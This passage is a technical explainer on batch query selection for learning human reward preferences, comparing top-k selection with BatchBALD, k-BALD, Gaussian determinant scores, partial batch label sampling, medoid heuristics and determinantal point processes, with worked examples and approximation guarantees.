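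A better reason to avoid repeats is that people's errors may not be independent. Someone who misjudges a pair of videos because they overlooked a pedestrian will probably overlook the pedestrian again a minute later. If the second answer always repeats the first one's error, the two answers together provide 0.531 bits rather than 0.742. Sending the repeated query to another person with the same preferences would come closer to the independence that the calculation assumes.

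### Why high scorers tend to be similar

The k highest-scoring queries are usually more alike than a random sample of the pool would be, which makes the independence assumption more harmful. They are alike because the score changes smoothly with the query. A slight change to a trajectory only slightly changes ψ, the difference in features, so the probability of each answer under every w, and therefore the score, hardly changes. Biyik and colleagues make this point about small perturbations of the robot's actions and illustrate it with a drawing of 16 candidate queries, in which the five chosen by top-k selection lie close together in the middle.

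The effect is especially strong near the best query, because a smooth function is almost flat at its peak. In the eight-value example, moving the cut one place from the middle lowers the score by 0.046 bits, and moving it two places lowers it by 0.189 bits, about four times as much. The best query's closest neighbours therefore score almost as high as it does and provide most of the same information.

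A finer pool makes this worse. If the passenger's value could be any of 8,000 equally likely numbers and the pool contained every possible cut, the two highest-scoring cuts would be the 4,000–4,000 cut and one of its immediate neighbours. Together they would give 1.002 bits, while two cuts that divide the range into thirds would give 1.585. Top-k selection gets 90% of the information that the best pair would give with eight values, but only 63% with 8,000, even though the larger pool contains better batches.

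Similar queries also score highly together, because a query scores well when it concerns something the system is uncertain about. The lecture on batch acquisition gives the example of a handwritten-digit classifier for which top-k selection picks many images of the digit 8. Similarly, if a reward model were very uncertain about speed and fairly certain about everything else, the ten highest-scoring queries would all be about speed.

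Two queries can be redundant even when they are far apart in feature space. Swapping the two trajectories in a query turns ψ into −ψ, but the answer carries the same information. The constraint that no two queries in a batch may share a trajectory rules out this swap, but it still allows a different pair of trajectories whose feature difference is close to −ψ. A pool made from random pairs should contain about as many of these as ordinary near-copies.

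High-scoring queries can also be unrelated. If the system is equally unsure about several reward weights, the highest-scoring queries may include questions about each of them. But top-k selection does not favor varied batches, so any variety depends on which queries are in the pool and what the system currently believes about the weights.

### When the assumption does little harm

Top-k selection can find the best batch even when total correlation is large. The joint value of a batch is its summed score minus its total correlation, so if every possible batch had the same total correlation, the batch with the highest sum would also have the highest joint value. The loss from top-k selection therefore depends on how much total correlation varies between batches. In the extreme case where the batch is the entire pool, total correlation may be very large, but every selection rule gives the same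 queries.

Overlap also matters little when each answer carries little information, as the 40% row of the table shows. This often happens late in learning, when the system can predict most of the person's choices and the queries it can't predict are mostly near-ties, where the person is unsure too. Kirsch argues that with unlimited training data the model's parameters converge and its predictions become independent of each other, so the total correlation falls towards zero. He conjectures that top-k selection is a good approximation at that stage but not early on.

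This argument holds only if answers are noisy or the pool is limited. If the passenger made no mistakes and the system could offer any price, some query would always cut the remaining range in half and provide a full bit of information. Near-copies of that query would be as redundant in the hundredth round as in the first. This doesn't happen with the logistic answer model and a fixed pool. Queries that separate nearly equal weights have nearly equal options, and people answer those almost at random.

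Image classification provides some evidence for the conjecture. The lecture describes an experiment on handwritten digits that froze the scores at some point in training and kept using them to choose images. Scores from a model trained on 20 labels worked well for about 20 more images, and scores from later in training worked for about 50. The ranking of the highest-scoring images went out of date faster than the ranking of the rest, which is a problem for greedy selection because it chooses only from those images. These numbers depend on the network and the images, so they don't give a safe batch size for reward learning, but they suggest that a system could start with small batches and use larger ones later.

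A robot that learns from a few dozen answers may never reach the stage where larger batches are safe. Its belief is broad at the start, so the answer to a well-chosen comparison can provide most of a bit of information. If the same batch includes a near-copy of that comparison, most of the information in the second answer is redundant.

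## How much top-k selection can lose

A top-k batch can teach a system less than the same number of queries asked one at a time, for two reasons. First, the system chooses all k queries before it sees any answers, which causes a batching loss in every batch method. Second, top-k selection ignores overlap between the queries, which causes an overlap loss found only in rules that score queries separately. A better selection rule can recover the overlap loss, but recovering the batching loss requires smaller batches.

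### Three questions about one weight

The passenger example, with its eight equally likely values and no mistakes, separates the two losses. The system now has three questions.

If the system asks three queries one at a time, it starts with the 4–4 cut, then halves the four values that remain, then halves the last two. Each answer gives 1 bit, so the three answers give 3 bits and identify the value exactly. A batch of three cuts divides the eight values into at most four groups. The best batch (2–6, 4–4 and 6–2) makes four groups of two, which gives 2 bits, so the batching loss is 1 bit.

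Top-3 selection picks the 4–4 cut and its two neighbours. These cuts produce groups of 3, 1, 1 and 3, so the batch provides 1.811 bits. The overlap loss is 0.189 bits, less than a fifth of the batching loss.

That calculation allows only one query per cut, but a real pool can hold many near-copies of the same query. If two pairs of trajectories make the 4–4 cut, top-3 selection takes both and a query that makes a neighbouring cut, and if three pairs make it, top-3 selection takes all three.

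| How the system chooses three questions | Information |
|---|---|
| One at a time | 3.000 bits |
| Best batch | 2.000 |
| Top-3, one copy of each cut | 1.811 |
| Top-3, two copies of the middle cut | 1.406 |
| Top-3, three or more copies of the middle cut | 1.000 |

The overlap loss thus ranges from 0.189 bits to a full bit, depending only on how many copies of one query the pool holds. Random selection is less sensitive to copies. Three different cuts drawn at random give 1.798 bits on average, so top-3 selection is hardly better than chance even without copies. With three copies of the middle cut and one of each other cut, a random batch averages 1.721 bits, while top-3 selection gives 1 bit.

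Both losses grow with batch size. With 1,024 possible values and ten questions, asking one at a time yields 10 bits, the best batch of ten cuts yields 3.459, and the ten cuts nearest the middle yield 1.092. Batching loses so much here because every query is about the same number, so the best second question depends heavily on the first answer. A batch of ten questions about ten unrelated weights, each splitting the belief evenly, would yield the full 10 bits.

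The system can recover lost information in later rounds, since it rescores the pool after each batch, but it wastes questions. If the pool holds three copies of every cut, top-3 selection spends each batch on one distinct question and needs nine answers to learn what one-at-a-time questioning learns from three. If the pool holds only one copy of each cut, top-3 selection gets fewer bits from the first batch than the most informative batch would, but takes fewer rounds on average, 1.75 against 2. It identifies the value after one batch if the value is 4 or 5, which happens a quarter of the time, and otherwise needs a second. Starting with the most informative batch always leaves two candidates, so it always needs a second batch.

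### The worst case for top-k selection

Top-k selection always gets at least 1/k of the information in the best batch. Let V(B) be the joint mutual information of a batch B, T the top-k batch, B* the best batch, and s₁ the highest single score in the pool.

1. T contains the query with score s₁, and extra answers never reduce the expected information, so V(T) ≥ s₁.
2. The joint value of a batch is never more than the sum of its separate scores, because total correlation is never negative. None of the k scores in B* exceeds s₁, so V(B*) ≤ k·s₁.
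3. Therefore V(T) ≥ V(B*)/k.

Duplicates show that no higher guarantee is possible. Suppose the pool has ten copies of a question worth 1 bit, and nine other questions about unrelated weights, each worth 0.99 bits. Top-10 selection takes the ten copies and gets 1 bit. The best batch takes one copy and the nine others and gets 9.91 bits. Top-10 selection gets 10.1% of the maximum, and this share approaches 10% as the nine other scores approach 1 bit.

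The loss is smaller if the person sometimes answers incorrectly. At a 10% error rate, ten copies of an evenly split question give 0.997 bits in total, while ten unrelated questions give 5.31 bits. Top-10 selection would therefore get 19% of the possible information if it picked the ten copies.

A system can often compute a better guarantee for the batch it has chosen. No batch has a larger sum of scores than the top-k batch, so V(B*) is at most that sum. Dividing V(T) by the sum therefore gives a lower bound on the share of V(B*) obtained. For the three cuts with one copy each, this bound is 1.811/2.909, or 62%, while the true share is 91%. The joint value of a batch of ten comparisons is quick to compute, so a designer could run this check every round and switch to another method when the ratio is low.

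### Why sequential greedy selection has a better guarantee

Sequential greedy selection, which scores each new query by what it adds to the batch, has a minimum share of

1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ

Golovin and Krause (2011) credit the underlying result to a 1978 paper by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher. The lecture *Submodularity & Batch Acquisition* gives a full proof in four steps.

1. Suppose the system has already chosen some queries, worth V so far. Adding all k queries of the best batch would bring the value to at least V(B*), so together they would add at least the gap V(B*) − V.
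2. The separate gains of those k queries, each measured against the current batch, add up to at least as much as their combined gain. This is where the proof needs submodularity.
3. At least one of the k queries would therefore close 1/k of the gap by itself. The system adds the query with the largest gain in the pool, so it closes at least as much.
4. Each addition leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the gap. After k additions, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of V(B*) is missing.

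| Batch size k | Minimum share, top-k | Minimum share, sequential greedy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.704 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.651 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.636 |

As k grows, the last column falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 0.632, but never below it. In the passenger example, sequential greedy selection does much better than its minimum. With three questions, it chooses the best batch, 4–4, 2–6 and 6–2, however many copies the pool holds. With two questions, it gets 1.5 of the available 1.561 bits, because it always starts with the middle cut, which isn't in the best pair.

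These are worst cases, so a method with a higher minimum won't necessarily do better on every pool. With batches of two and no ties, sequential greedy selection can't do worse than top-k selection, because both start with the same query and the sequential method then adds the best partner for it. With batches of three or more, an early choice can make later ones less useful, and top-k selection can occasionally choose the better batch.

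Joint mutual information is submodular because answers are independent once w is known, as Kirsch and colleagues prove. A query's gain is the uncertainty about its answer given the other answers in the batch, minus the person's indecision. Enlarging the batch can't increase that uncertainty and doesn't change the indecision, so the gain can't increase.

This reasoning fails if people's mistakes are connected. Suppose the person in the earlier case has a 50% chance of having confused the two buttons. The answer to one button question is then worth nothing, but two answers about unrelated weights are together worth 1 bit. Now add some questions that the robot asks aloud, each worth 0.01 bits. Sequential greedy selection takes a spoken question first because every button question scores zero on its own, and it takes another spoken question second for the same reason. It ends with 0.02 bits when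 1 bit was available, far below 75%.

### Theorem 3.1 of the 2018 paper

For top-k selection in reward learning, the formal result comes from Bıyık and Sadigh. Their Theorem 3.1 measures progress by volume removed: each answer scales down the weight vectors that made it unlikely, and the removed volume is the total probability that this takes away before the system rescales the belief. The comparison is with the best adaptive strategy, which sees every answer before it chooses the next query. With batches of b queries, top-k selection removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume after

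b ln(1/ε)

times as many queries. For b = 10 and ε = 0.05, that is 30 times as many. If the best strategy asks 20 questions, the theorem allows top-k selection 600 to remove 95% as much.

The logarithm comes from a general result about greedy selection with one query at a time. According to *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni, 2019), ℓ greedy steps obtain at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/m) of the value of the best m-step strategy. Setting ℓ = m ln(1/ε) makes this fraction 1 − ε. An earlier paper by Sadigh and three co-authors applied the idea to volume removal.

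Bıyık and Sadigh extend it to batches by observing that the highest-scoring query is always in the top-k batch. Even if the other b − 1 queries remove no volume, each batch does as much as one step of the one-at-a-time method, though it uses b times as many queries. The theorem also covers successive elimination, their heuristic that repeatedly discards the lower scorer of the two closest queries, because it never discards the highest-scoring query. It doesn't cover their two medoid methods, which can discard that query.

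The theorem proves that top-k selection eventually succeeds, but it doesn't show that the rest of the batch is useful. Any rule that asked the best query and filled the batch with nine copies of it would have the same guarantee. The theorem also doesn't distinguish top-k selection from successive elimination, which was designed to fix its main fault. Top-k selection can, however, need the full b times as many answers. In the pool with three copies of every cut, where b = 3, it needed nine answers instead of three.

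Volume is also a doubtful measure of progress, because a query comparing two identical trajectories is optimal by this measure. Either answer halves the unnormalized probability of every weight vector, so the volume halves but the belief stays the same. A system could satisfy the theorem with such queries and learn nothing. The random pool makes exact copies within a query unlikely, but the theorem doesn't depend on that.

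### Batches against fully adaptive selection

Chen and Krause (2013), in *Near-optimal Batch Mode Active Learning and Adaptive Submodular Optimization*, prove that a simple greedy strategy is competitive with the best batch strategy. They also find that, in some cases, batch selection does almost as well as a fully sequential strategy. The guarantee for their greedy strategy can't extend to top-k selection in general. If every question had ten copies, top-10 selection would fill each batch with copies of one question and need ten times as many batches as a method that asked ten different questions in each.

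The theorem requires adaptive submodularity, which is stricter than ordinary submodularity. A query's expected gain must never rise as answers come in, whatever those answers are. The survey *Active Learning* (2020) traces the batch guarantee to the fact that version-space reduction, the amount of probability on hypotheses that the answers rule out, has this property. Mutual information lacks it, as the passenger example shows. At the start, the 1–7 cut has an expected gain of 0.544 bits. If the passenger refuses to give up 4.5 metres, only values 1 to 4 remain, and the same cut's expected gain rises to 0.811 bits, even though the expected number of values it rules out falls from 1.75 to 1.5. Chen and Krause's result therefore doesn't automatically apply to systems that score queries in bits.

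Later papers differ in emphasis on how batches compare with fully adaptive selection. The review *Learning and Optimization with Submodular Functions* (2015) describes a greedy batch method as competitive with one-at-a-time active learning, omitting Chen and Krause's qualifier "in some cases". Tang and Yuan (2021), in *Partial-Adaptive Submodular Maximization*, write that the approximation ratio becomes "arbitrarily bad" against the best fully adaptive strategy. Both descriptions can be right if batches are competitive only in special cases, but Tang and Yuan's is safer to rely on when nothing is known about the pool.

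Esfandiari and his co-authors construct a case in which batch selection does badly. A large pool of items is divided at random into kinds, with half the items in one kind, a quarter in the next, an eighth in the next, and so on. The aim is to collect as many kinds as possible, and choosing an item reveals all the others of its kind. A strategy that picks one item at a time can avoid the kinds it has already seen, so it gets ten kinds from ten picks. A batch of ten chosen all at once gets about 3.7 kinds on average, and no selection rule can improve on that, because the items can't be told apart in advance. For fixed batches of size r, they prove that the worst-case loss grows at least as fast as r/log² r. The result leaves out constant factors, so it gives no useful number for r = 10.

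Varying the batch size helps. Esfandiari and colleagues add items to a batch only while the best item chosen without the batch's answers is expected to be nearly as good as the best item chosen with them. Their method achieves nearly 1 − 1/e of the value of the best fully sequential strategy, and the number of rounds grows only as log n · log k for n items in the pool and k selections in total. Tang and Yuan close a batch when the remaining gains fall below α times their level at its start, where α is a number between 0 and 1 set by the designer. They guarantee α/e of the best adaptive value, about 18% for α = 0.5, for a wider class of problems in which an extra item can do harm. Bıyık and Sadigh used a fixed batch size but suggested starting with small batches and enlarging them, since early answers are the most informative.

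### Wrong beliefs, rough scores and the final behaviour

All the guarantees above assume that the system's model of the person is correct. Theorem 3.1 explicitly assumes that people answer according to the logistic curve. If the passenger makes mistakes 10% of the time but the model assumes none, the system still calculates that one-at-a-time questioning yields 3 bits. All three answers are correct only 73% of the time, so in the other 27% the system assigns probability 1 to a wrong value. Repeating the middle cut three times, the worst batch in the earlier table, would have exposed some of the mistakes.

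The proofs also assume exact scores. Theorem 3.1 ignores errors from sampling the weights and trajectories and from imperfect optimisation. In practice the system estimates joint values from perhaps 1,000 weight vectors. If these are equally weighted, the estimate can never exceed log₂ 1,000, about 10 bits, so good and excellent batches of 50 get nearly the same estimate. Kirsch and colleagues list noise in their estimates as a limitation, and suggest it may be why accuracy dropped slightly in batches of 40. If each estimated gain can be wrong by up to δ bits, the guaranteed value of sequential greedy selection falls by at most 2kδ bits. With k = 10 and δ = 0.02 that could be 0.4 bits, which is serious when the last few queries each add only a few hundredths of a bit.

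More information about w doesn't always make the robot behave better. Suppose the car only has to choose between two routes, and the faster one passes 4.5 metres closer to other traffic. The 4–4 cut determines which route the passenger prefers, so the remaining 2 bits about the exact value of w don't affect the choice. Three copies of that cut would lose half the information in the best batch, but the car would still choose the right route every time. If the car had to choose among many routes with different trade-offs, it would have to guess which of the four remaining values was correct after the same batch.

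## Methods that choose the batch jointly

To avoid the overlap loss, a system has to estimate how much information the answers to different queries would share. It can calculate this from the answer model, which gives the joint mutual information directly, or it can assume that queries with similar ψ vectors give similar information and pick queries that lie far apart. The batch methods that Biyik and colleagues built for robots use distance. This keeps the computation simple, but distance is sometimes a very poor measure of which queries are redundant.

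### Estimating the joint value from sampled weights

Kirsch and colleagues gave the name BatchBALD to sequential greedy selection on the joint mutual information. They designed it for labelling images, but the same calculation works for comparisons.

Knowing the probability of each separate answer is not enough for this calculation, as *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) points out. Two queries that each have a 50:50 answer could be copies of each other or have nothing in common. BatchBALD gets the missing information from the fact that answers are independent once w is known:

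1. Draw M weight vectors from the belief, and compute the probability of answer A to every candidate query under each of them.
2. For each candidate, list every pattern of answers the person could give to the batch plus that candidate. Under one weight vector, the probability of a pattern is the product of the probabilities of its answers.
3. Average this product over the M weight vectors to get the pattern's probability under the belief.
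4. Compute the entropy of the pattern probabilities and subtract the person's average indecision on each query. This gives the estimated joint mutual information.
5. Add the candidate with the highest estimate to the batch, and return to step 2 until the batch has k queries.

In the car example, the belief contains only two weight vectors, so the calculation is short. If the system asks the speed-against-distance query twice, the patterns AA and BB each have probability 0.455, and AB and BA each have probability 0.045. The joint entropy is 1.438 bits. Subtracting the 0.551 bits due to the person's indecision leaves 0.887 bits, which matches the 0.89 bits found earlier.

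All the probabilities in a pattern must come from the same sampled model, because otherwise the dependence between answers disappears. Kirsch and colleagues sample models by randomly switching off parts of one neural network, so for each sample they have to keep the same parts switched off for every image. In a linear reward model each sample is a single vector w, so the problem doesn't arise.

#### The number of patterns

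Each new query splits every existing pattern of answers in two, one where the person answers A and one where they answer B. The number of patterns therefore doubles with each query, reaching 1,024 for a batch of ten, about a million for twenty and about 10¹⁵ for fifty.

This is manageable for batches of ten. The system can store the products for the queries already in the batch, so testing a candidate takes one more multiplication for each pattern and weight vector. With 200 candidates and 1,000 weight vectors, choosing the whole batch takes about 400 million multiplications, which is less work than scoring the pool. Finding the exact best batch still takes too much computation, but sequential greedy selection from the shortlist of Biyik and colleagues looks feasible.

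When each query has two possible answers, adding a query doubles the number of answer patterns. For larger batches, the system can avoid this growth by sampling 10,000 patterns, as BatchBALD does for images. Listing every pattern should stay faster up to about 13 queries, which have 8,192 patterns.

Even when patterns are sampled, the number of weight vectors needed for an accurate estimate also grows exponentially with the batch size, which Hu and Mussmann consider a more serious problem. Suppose a batch contains ten unrelated questions, each splitting the belief evenly, and the person never makes mistakes. All 1,024 answer patterns are equally likely, and each weight vector predicts exactly one of them. A sample of 1,000 vectors covers only about 640 patterns, so the estimate averages about 9.15 bits when the true value is 10. A batch of eight unrelated questions and two copies has a true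 value of 8 bits, and its estimate averages about 7.8. The estimated gap between the two batches is therefore about 1.3 bits instead of 2. With 10,000 vectors, the first batch's estimate would be about 9.9 bits, but that is still far too few vectors for batches of twenty.

#### Subtracting overlaps

k-BALD, which Kirsch proposed in 2023, avoids listing patterns for the whole batch. The k in its name isn't the batch size but the largest number of answers whose overlap it considers together. The simplest useful version, 2-BALD, scores a candidate q by

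MI(a_q; w) − Σ MI(a_q; aᵢ)

where the sum runs over the queries already in the batch. Each overlap involves two answers, so it needs only four patterns however large the batch is. On images of handwritten digits, doubling the batch from five to ten increased BatchBALD's selection time from 1 minute to 30, and 2-BALD's from 1 minute to 2.

2-BALD subtracts each pairwise overlap separately, so it can subtract the same shared information twice. In the example of the passenger with eight possible values, suppose the batch already contains the 4–4 and 2–6 cuts. The 6–2 cut is worth 0.811 bits by itself. It shares 0.311 bits with the 4–4 cut and 0.123 with the 2–6 cut, so 2-BALD scores it at 0.377. It would actually add 0.5 bits, because the 0.123 bits are already part of what it shares with the 4–4 cut. 3-BALD adds the three-way overlap back and gets this case right, but it requires computing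 many more terms.

In a larger batch these errors accumulate, and 2-BALD eventually favors uninformative queries because they have no overlap to subtract. Kirsch suggests computing both 2-BALD and 3-BALD and adding no more queries to the batch when the two diverge too much. He also suggests picking the highest-scoring query, discarding every query whose overlap with it exceeds a threshold, and repeating. If the batch can stop early, this second method would never add an uninformative query merely because it overlaps with nothing. He left both ideas for future work.

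### When answers are numbers with Gaussian noise

The joint value has a simple formula if the person reports how much better A is as a number, instead of choosing between A and B. Suppose the reported number is

y = w·ψ + noise

where the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², and the belief about w is Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. The formula takes four steps.

1. Before the person answers, the k numbers are jointly Gaussian with covariance K + σ²I, where Kᵢⱼ = ψᵢ·ψⱼ and I is the identity matrix.
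2. The entropy of k Gaussian numbers with covariance C is ½ log₂((2πe)ᵏ det C), where det is the determinant.
3. If w is known, only the noise remains. Its covariance is σ²I.
4. The mutual information is the first entropy minus the second. The constants cancel and leave

   MI = ½ log₂ det(I + K/σ²)

If two queries have ψ vectors of length 1 and σ² = 1, each query alone gives ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits. If the vectors are orthogonal, meaning that the queries concern unrelated combinations of features, the determinant is 2 × 2 = 4 and the pair gives 1 bit. If the vectors are identical, the determinant is 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3 and the pair gives 0.79 bits. In general, the pair gives ½ log₂(4 − c²) bits, where c is the cosine of the angle between the vectors.

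The repeat still adds 0.29 bits because it averages out some of the noise. When answers are more precise, a repeat adds less relative to the first answer. If σ² = 0.01, the first answer gives 3.33 bits and the repeat adds 0.50.

The formula also makes sequential greedy selection fast. A candidate adds ½ log₂(1 + v/σ²) bits, where v is the variance of w·ψ that would remain once the queries already in the batch were answered. This variance doesn't depend on what the answers are, so a system that asked one question at a time would choose the same queries, and batching would lose nothing relative to it. In the passenger example, the best next question does depend on the earlier answers.

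For comparisons, the formula is an approximation. When the options are nearly equal, the slope of the logistic curve makes one choice about as informative as a reported number with noise variance 4. For a query of length 1, the formula then gives ½ log₂ 1.25 = 0.16 bits, while the exact value for the logistic model is 0.14. The approximation fails for queries with very large feature differences. With noise variance 4, the formula gives more than 1 bit once the variance of w·ψ exceeds 12, but a two-way answer can carry at most 1 bit.

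#### Large batches in 2025

Ober and colleagues use a determinant in a different way to handle batches of 50. The probability of each answer to a query, P(A | w), varies across the sampled values of w, and the probabilities for related queries rise and fall together. The method treats these probabilities as Gaussian, estimates their covariance matrix C, and scores a batch by log det C. With more than two classes it adds up one such term per class, but comparisons need only one matrix because P(B | w) = 1 − P(A | w).

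A batch can be scored by the determinant of a matrix with one row for each query. If two queries are identical, their rows are too, so the determinant is zero, the lowest possible score. Building a batch of k queries greedily takes work proportional to the number of candidates times k², so going from ten queries to fifty multiplies the work by 25.

Unlike the Gaussian formula, log det C has no identity matrix and therefore no noise term. It scores a batch as if each answer would reveal the exact probability that the person prefers A, but the system learns only one choice from each answer. The Gaussian assumption is also doubtful early in learning, when the belief is so broad that many of the probabilities are close to 0 or 1 and few are in between.

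If the batch contains at least as many queries as there are sampled models, the estimated determinant is always zero. Ober and colleagues therefore use shrinkage, a standard correction that blends the estimated matrix with a simpler one. This should have a side effect similar to adding noise, because a batch with an exact repeat no longer has a determinant of exactly zero.

### Filling in the missing answers

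Hu and Mussmann's 2025 method, partial batch label sampling, samples plausible answers to the queries already in the batch and continues selecting queries as if those answers were real. Hu and Mussmann call each set of sampled answers a universe.

1. Create m universes. In each one, sample an answer to every query in the pool from the current model, keeping the answers within a universe consistent with each other.
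2. Score every candidate in each universe as if it were the only query to be asked, and average its scores over the universes.
3. Add the candidate with the highest average to the batch.
4. In each universe, update the model on that universe's answer to the new query, and return to step 2.
5. When the batch is full, send it to the person and discard the invented answers.

A near-copy of a chosen query scores poorly because every universe already contains an answer to the original. The method scores one query at a time, so it never needs the probability of a long pattern of answers. Each update must draw new weight vectors. Reweighting the original 1,000 vectors to fit the invented answers would take less computation, but ten answers that each rule out half of them would leave about one.

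Hu and Mussmann combine the method with expected predictive information gain, a score that measures how much an answer would reveal about the answers to other queries, rather than about w. This partly addresses the earlier problem that some information about w does not affect the robot's choices. The designer would have to supply a set of queries that resemble the choices the robot will face.

The researchers prove that the expected loss from each choice falls in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of universes, so halving the loss takes four times as many universes. The bound is very loose. With 200 candidates and ten universes, the number they used, it guarantees with 95% confidence that the chosen query is within 1.29 bits of the best one. A two-way answer carries at most one bit, so this guarantees nothing for such queries. Guaranteeing a choice within 0.1 bits of the best would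 take about 1,660 universes. Ten were still enough for good results in their experiments.

They also tested a version that needs less computation, with a single universe containing the most likely answer to each query. It resembles Kriging Believer, an older technique for choosing batches of experiments, which fills in one predicted outcome for each experiment still under way. The passenger example shows how using a single universe can lead to a worse batch. When the score is information about the weight, the system first picks the 4–4 cut and has to assume an answer, although both are equally likely. If it assumes that the passenger accepts, it splits the values from 5 to 8 with the 6–2 cut, then splits one of the remaining pairs. The three cuts give groups of 4, 2, 1 and 1, or 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits for the best batch and 1.811 bits for top-3 selection with one copy of each cut.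 With many sampled universes, each answer would appear in about half of them, and the method would find the 2-bit batch.

### Choosing queries that lie far apart

Bıyık and Sadigh's three heuristics all choose from the shortlist of the 200 highest-scoring queries and use the Euclidean distance between ψ vectors.

Medoid selection divides the shortlist into k clusters and takes the medoid of each, the query with the smallest average distance to the others in its cluster. The k-means algorithm would instead use each cluster's average ψ, but there may be no pair of trajectories with that ψ, and even if there is, it may not be very informative. Medoid selection ignores the scores once the shortlist exists, so it can leave out the best query.

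Boundary medoid selection spreads the batch out further. It keeps only the queries on the convex hull of the shortlist, the outer surface of the smallest convex shape that contains all the ψ vectors, and then clusters those. It therefore never chooses a query in the interior, even a very informative one. With one feature, the hull has only two points, too few for a batch of ten. The extra step changes little when there are very many features, because nearly every query is then on the hull.

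Successive elimination finds the two closest queries on the shortlist, removes the one with the lower score, and repeats until k remain. Because it compares scores only within the closest pair, an isolated query stays in the batch however low its score is.

To see how differently these rules behave, suppose the shortlist has four queries whose ψ vectors lie along a line, and the system must choose two.

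| Position on the line | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.40 |

Top-k selection takes the queries at 1 and 1.5, which are close together. Medoid selection groups the first three queries and takes 1 and 6. Boundary medoid selection takes the two ends, 0 and 6. Successive elimination removes 1.5, then 0, which also leaves 1 and 6. The last three methods all choose the query at 6, although its score is much lower than the others'. A real shortlist is less likely to contain such a low-scoring query, because the first cut has already removed most of the pool.

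#### Determinantal point processes

A determinantal point process (DPP) is a probability distribution over sets that gives higher probability to sets whose members differ from each other. Bıyık, Anari and colleagues (2019) argue in *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* that earlier methods combined informativeness and diversity in ad hoc ways, and that a DPP combines them in a principled way. In 2024, Bıyık and colleagues adopted the DPP as their main method for reward learning.

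The method puts scores and similarities into one matrix, called the kernel:

Lᵢⱼ = qᵢ Sᵢⱼ qⱼ

Here qᵢ is the mutual information of query i, and Sᵢⱼ is the similarity of queries i and j:

Sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖² / 2ℓ²)

The similarity is 1 for identical queries and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the length ℓ. The probability of a batch is proportional to the determinant of the part of L that belongs to its queries. For two queries this is

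q₁² q₂² (1 − S₁₂²)

| Pair | Scores | Similarity | Sum of scores | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies | 1 and 1 | 0.95 | 2.0 | 1 × (1 − 0.9025) = 0.0975 |
| Different questions | 1 and 0.8 | 0.10 | 1.8 | 0.64 × (1 − 0.01) = 0.634 |

Top-k selection picks the near-copies because their scores have the larger sum. The DPP is six and a half times as likely to select the other pair. Each query can be drawn as an arrow whose length is its score, with similar queries pointing in similar directions. The determinant is the squared volume of the box that the arrows span, so longer arrows and wider angles between them both make a batch more probable.

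Biyik and colleagues look for the most probable batch under this distribution rather than drawing one at random. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, so they add one query at a time, choosing whichever makes the determinant largest. In the four-query example with ℓ = 1, this picks the query at 1 and then the one at 0, which has a good score and is reasonably far away. The queries at 0 and 1.5 are a slightly better pair, with a determinant of 0.22 against 0.16, but the procedure can't choose them because it starts with the highest-scoring query, at 1.

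In the worst case the procedure does much worse than this, and its guarantee is far weaker than the 63% guarantee for sequential greedy selection on mutual information. The 2019 paper describes another algorithm, maximum coordinate rounding, that always finds a batch whose determinant is within a factor of eᵏ of the largest, or about 22,000 for k = 10. The guarantee of any efficient algorithm must worsen exponentially with k, unless NP-hard problems can be solved efficiently. Biyik and colleagues still use the simpler procedure, because rounding takes much more computation for large batches.

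The designer also has to set γ, the exponent that weights the scores against diversity. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) tunes it on 100 simulated reward functions for each task, tests it on 100 others, and suggests doing the same before working with real people. This partly answers Hu and Mussmann's objection that tuning active learning is impractical, since simulation requires no answers from people. But the tuned value will suit real people only if the simulated people resemble them.

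Like log det C, the DPP's determinant has no noise term, so a batch containing an exact repeat always has probability zero, even when people make so many errors that a repeat would be almost as useful as a new question. Adding the identity matrix to L, as in the Gaussian formula, would allow some repetition.

### Why distance is a poor measure of overlap

The DPP and the three heuristics all assume that queries with distant ψ vectors provide different information. Mirrored queries, ψ and −ψ, are the clearest counterexample, because they are the same question but lie on opposite sides of the origin. The table compares three possible partners for a query whose ψ vector has length 1, using ℓ = 0.5 for the DPP and the Gaussian formula with σ² = 1 to calculate the information.

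| Partner | Distance | Similarity | DPP determinant, scores of 1 | Joint information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ψ again | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.79 bits |
| An orthogonal query | 1.41 | 0.018 | 0.9997 | 1.00 |
| −ψ | 2 | 0.0003 | 1.0000 | 0.79 |

Among vectors of length 1, −ψ is the farthest from ψ, so a method that maximises distance is slightly biased towards this kind of redundancy. The Gaussian formula handles mirrored queries correctly because it depends on the square of the cosine. A DPP could do the same by using the squared cosine between ψ vectors as its similarity, which still gives a valid kernel.

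#### Distance ignores what the system already knows

Suppose the system has learned that the passenger doesn't care about the car's heading angle. Two queries that differ only in heading are now the same question, but the straight-line distance between their ψ vectors doesn't change as the system learns, so it can still be large. With a general belief, the entries of K in the Gaussian formula become ψᵢᵀΣψⱼ, where Σ is the covariance of the belief about w. If the belief has no remaining uncertainty about a weight, differences in that feature don't affect these entries.

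A method can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose the passenger would give up somewhere between 0 and 8 metres of distance for the extra speed, with every value equally likely, and always answers correctly. Queries at 3.95 and 4.05 metres are nearly identical and give 1.08 bits together. Once more answers have narrowed the range to between 3.9 and 4.1 metres, the same two queries divide it into a quarter, a half and a quarter, and give 1.5 bits out of a possible 1.585.

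The three heuristics handle this better than the DPP because they depend only on the relative distances between queries on the shortlist. The DPP measures distance against a fixed length ℓ. If all the queries on the shortlist are within a small fraction of ℓ of each other, the DPP treats them all as near-copies, and small differences in distance then outweigh the scores.

#### Changing the units

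Changing the units of a feature can change which queries a distance method removes. Suppose three queries have ψ = (3, −3), (4, −3) and (3, −6), where the first number is the difference in speed in metres per second and the second is the difference in distance in metres. The first two queries are closest, at a distance of 1. If the designer measures speed in kilometres per hour instead, the distance between those two becomes 3.6, and the first and third queries are now closest, at a distance of 3. Successive elimination would then remove a query from that pair instead, even though the videos and the person's answers are the same. The joint mutual information doesn't change if the designer also converts the belief about w to the new units.

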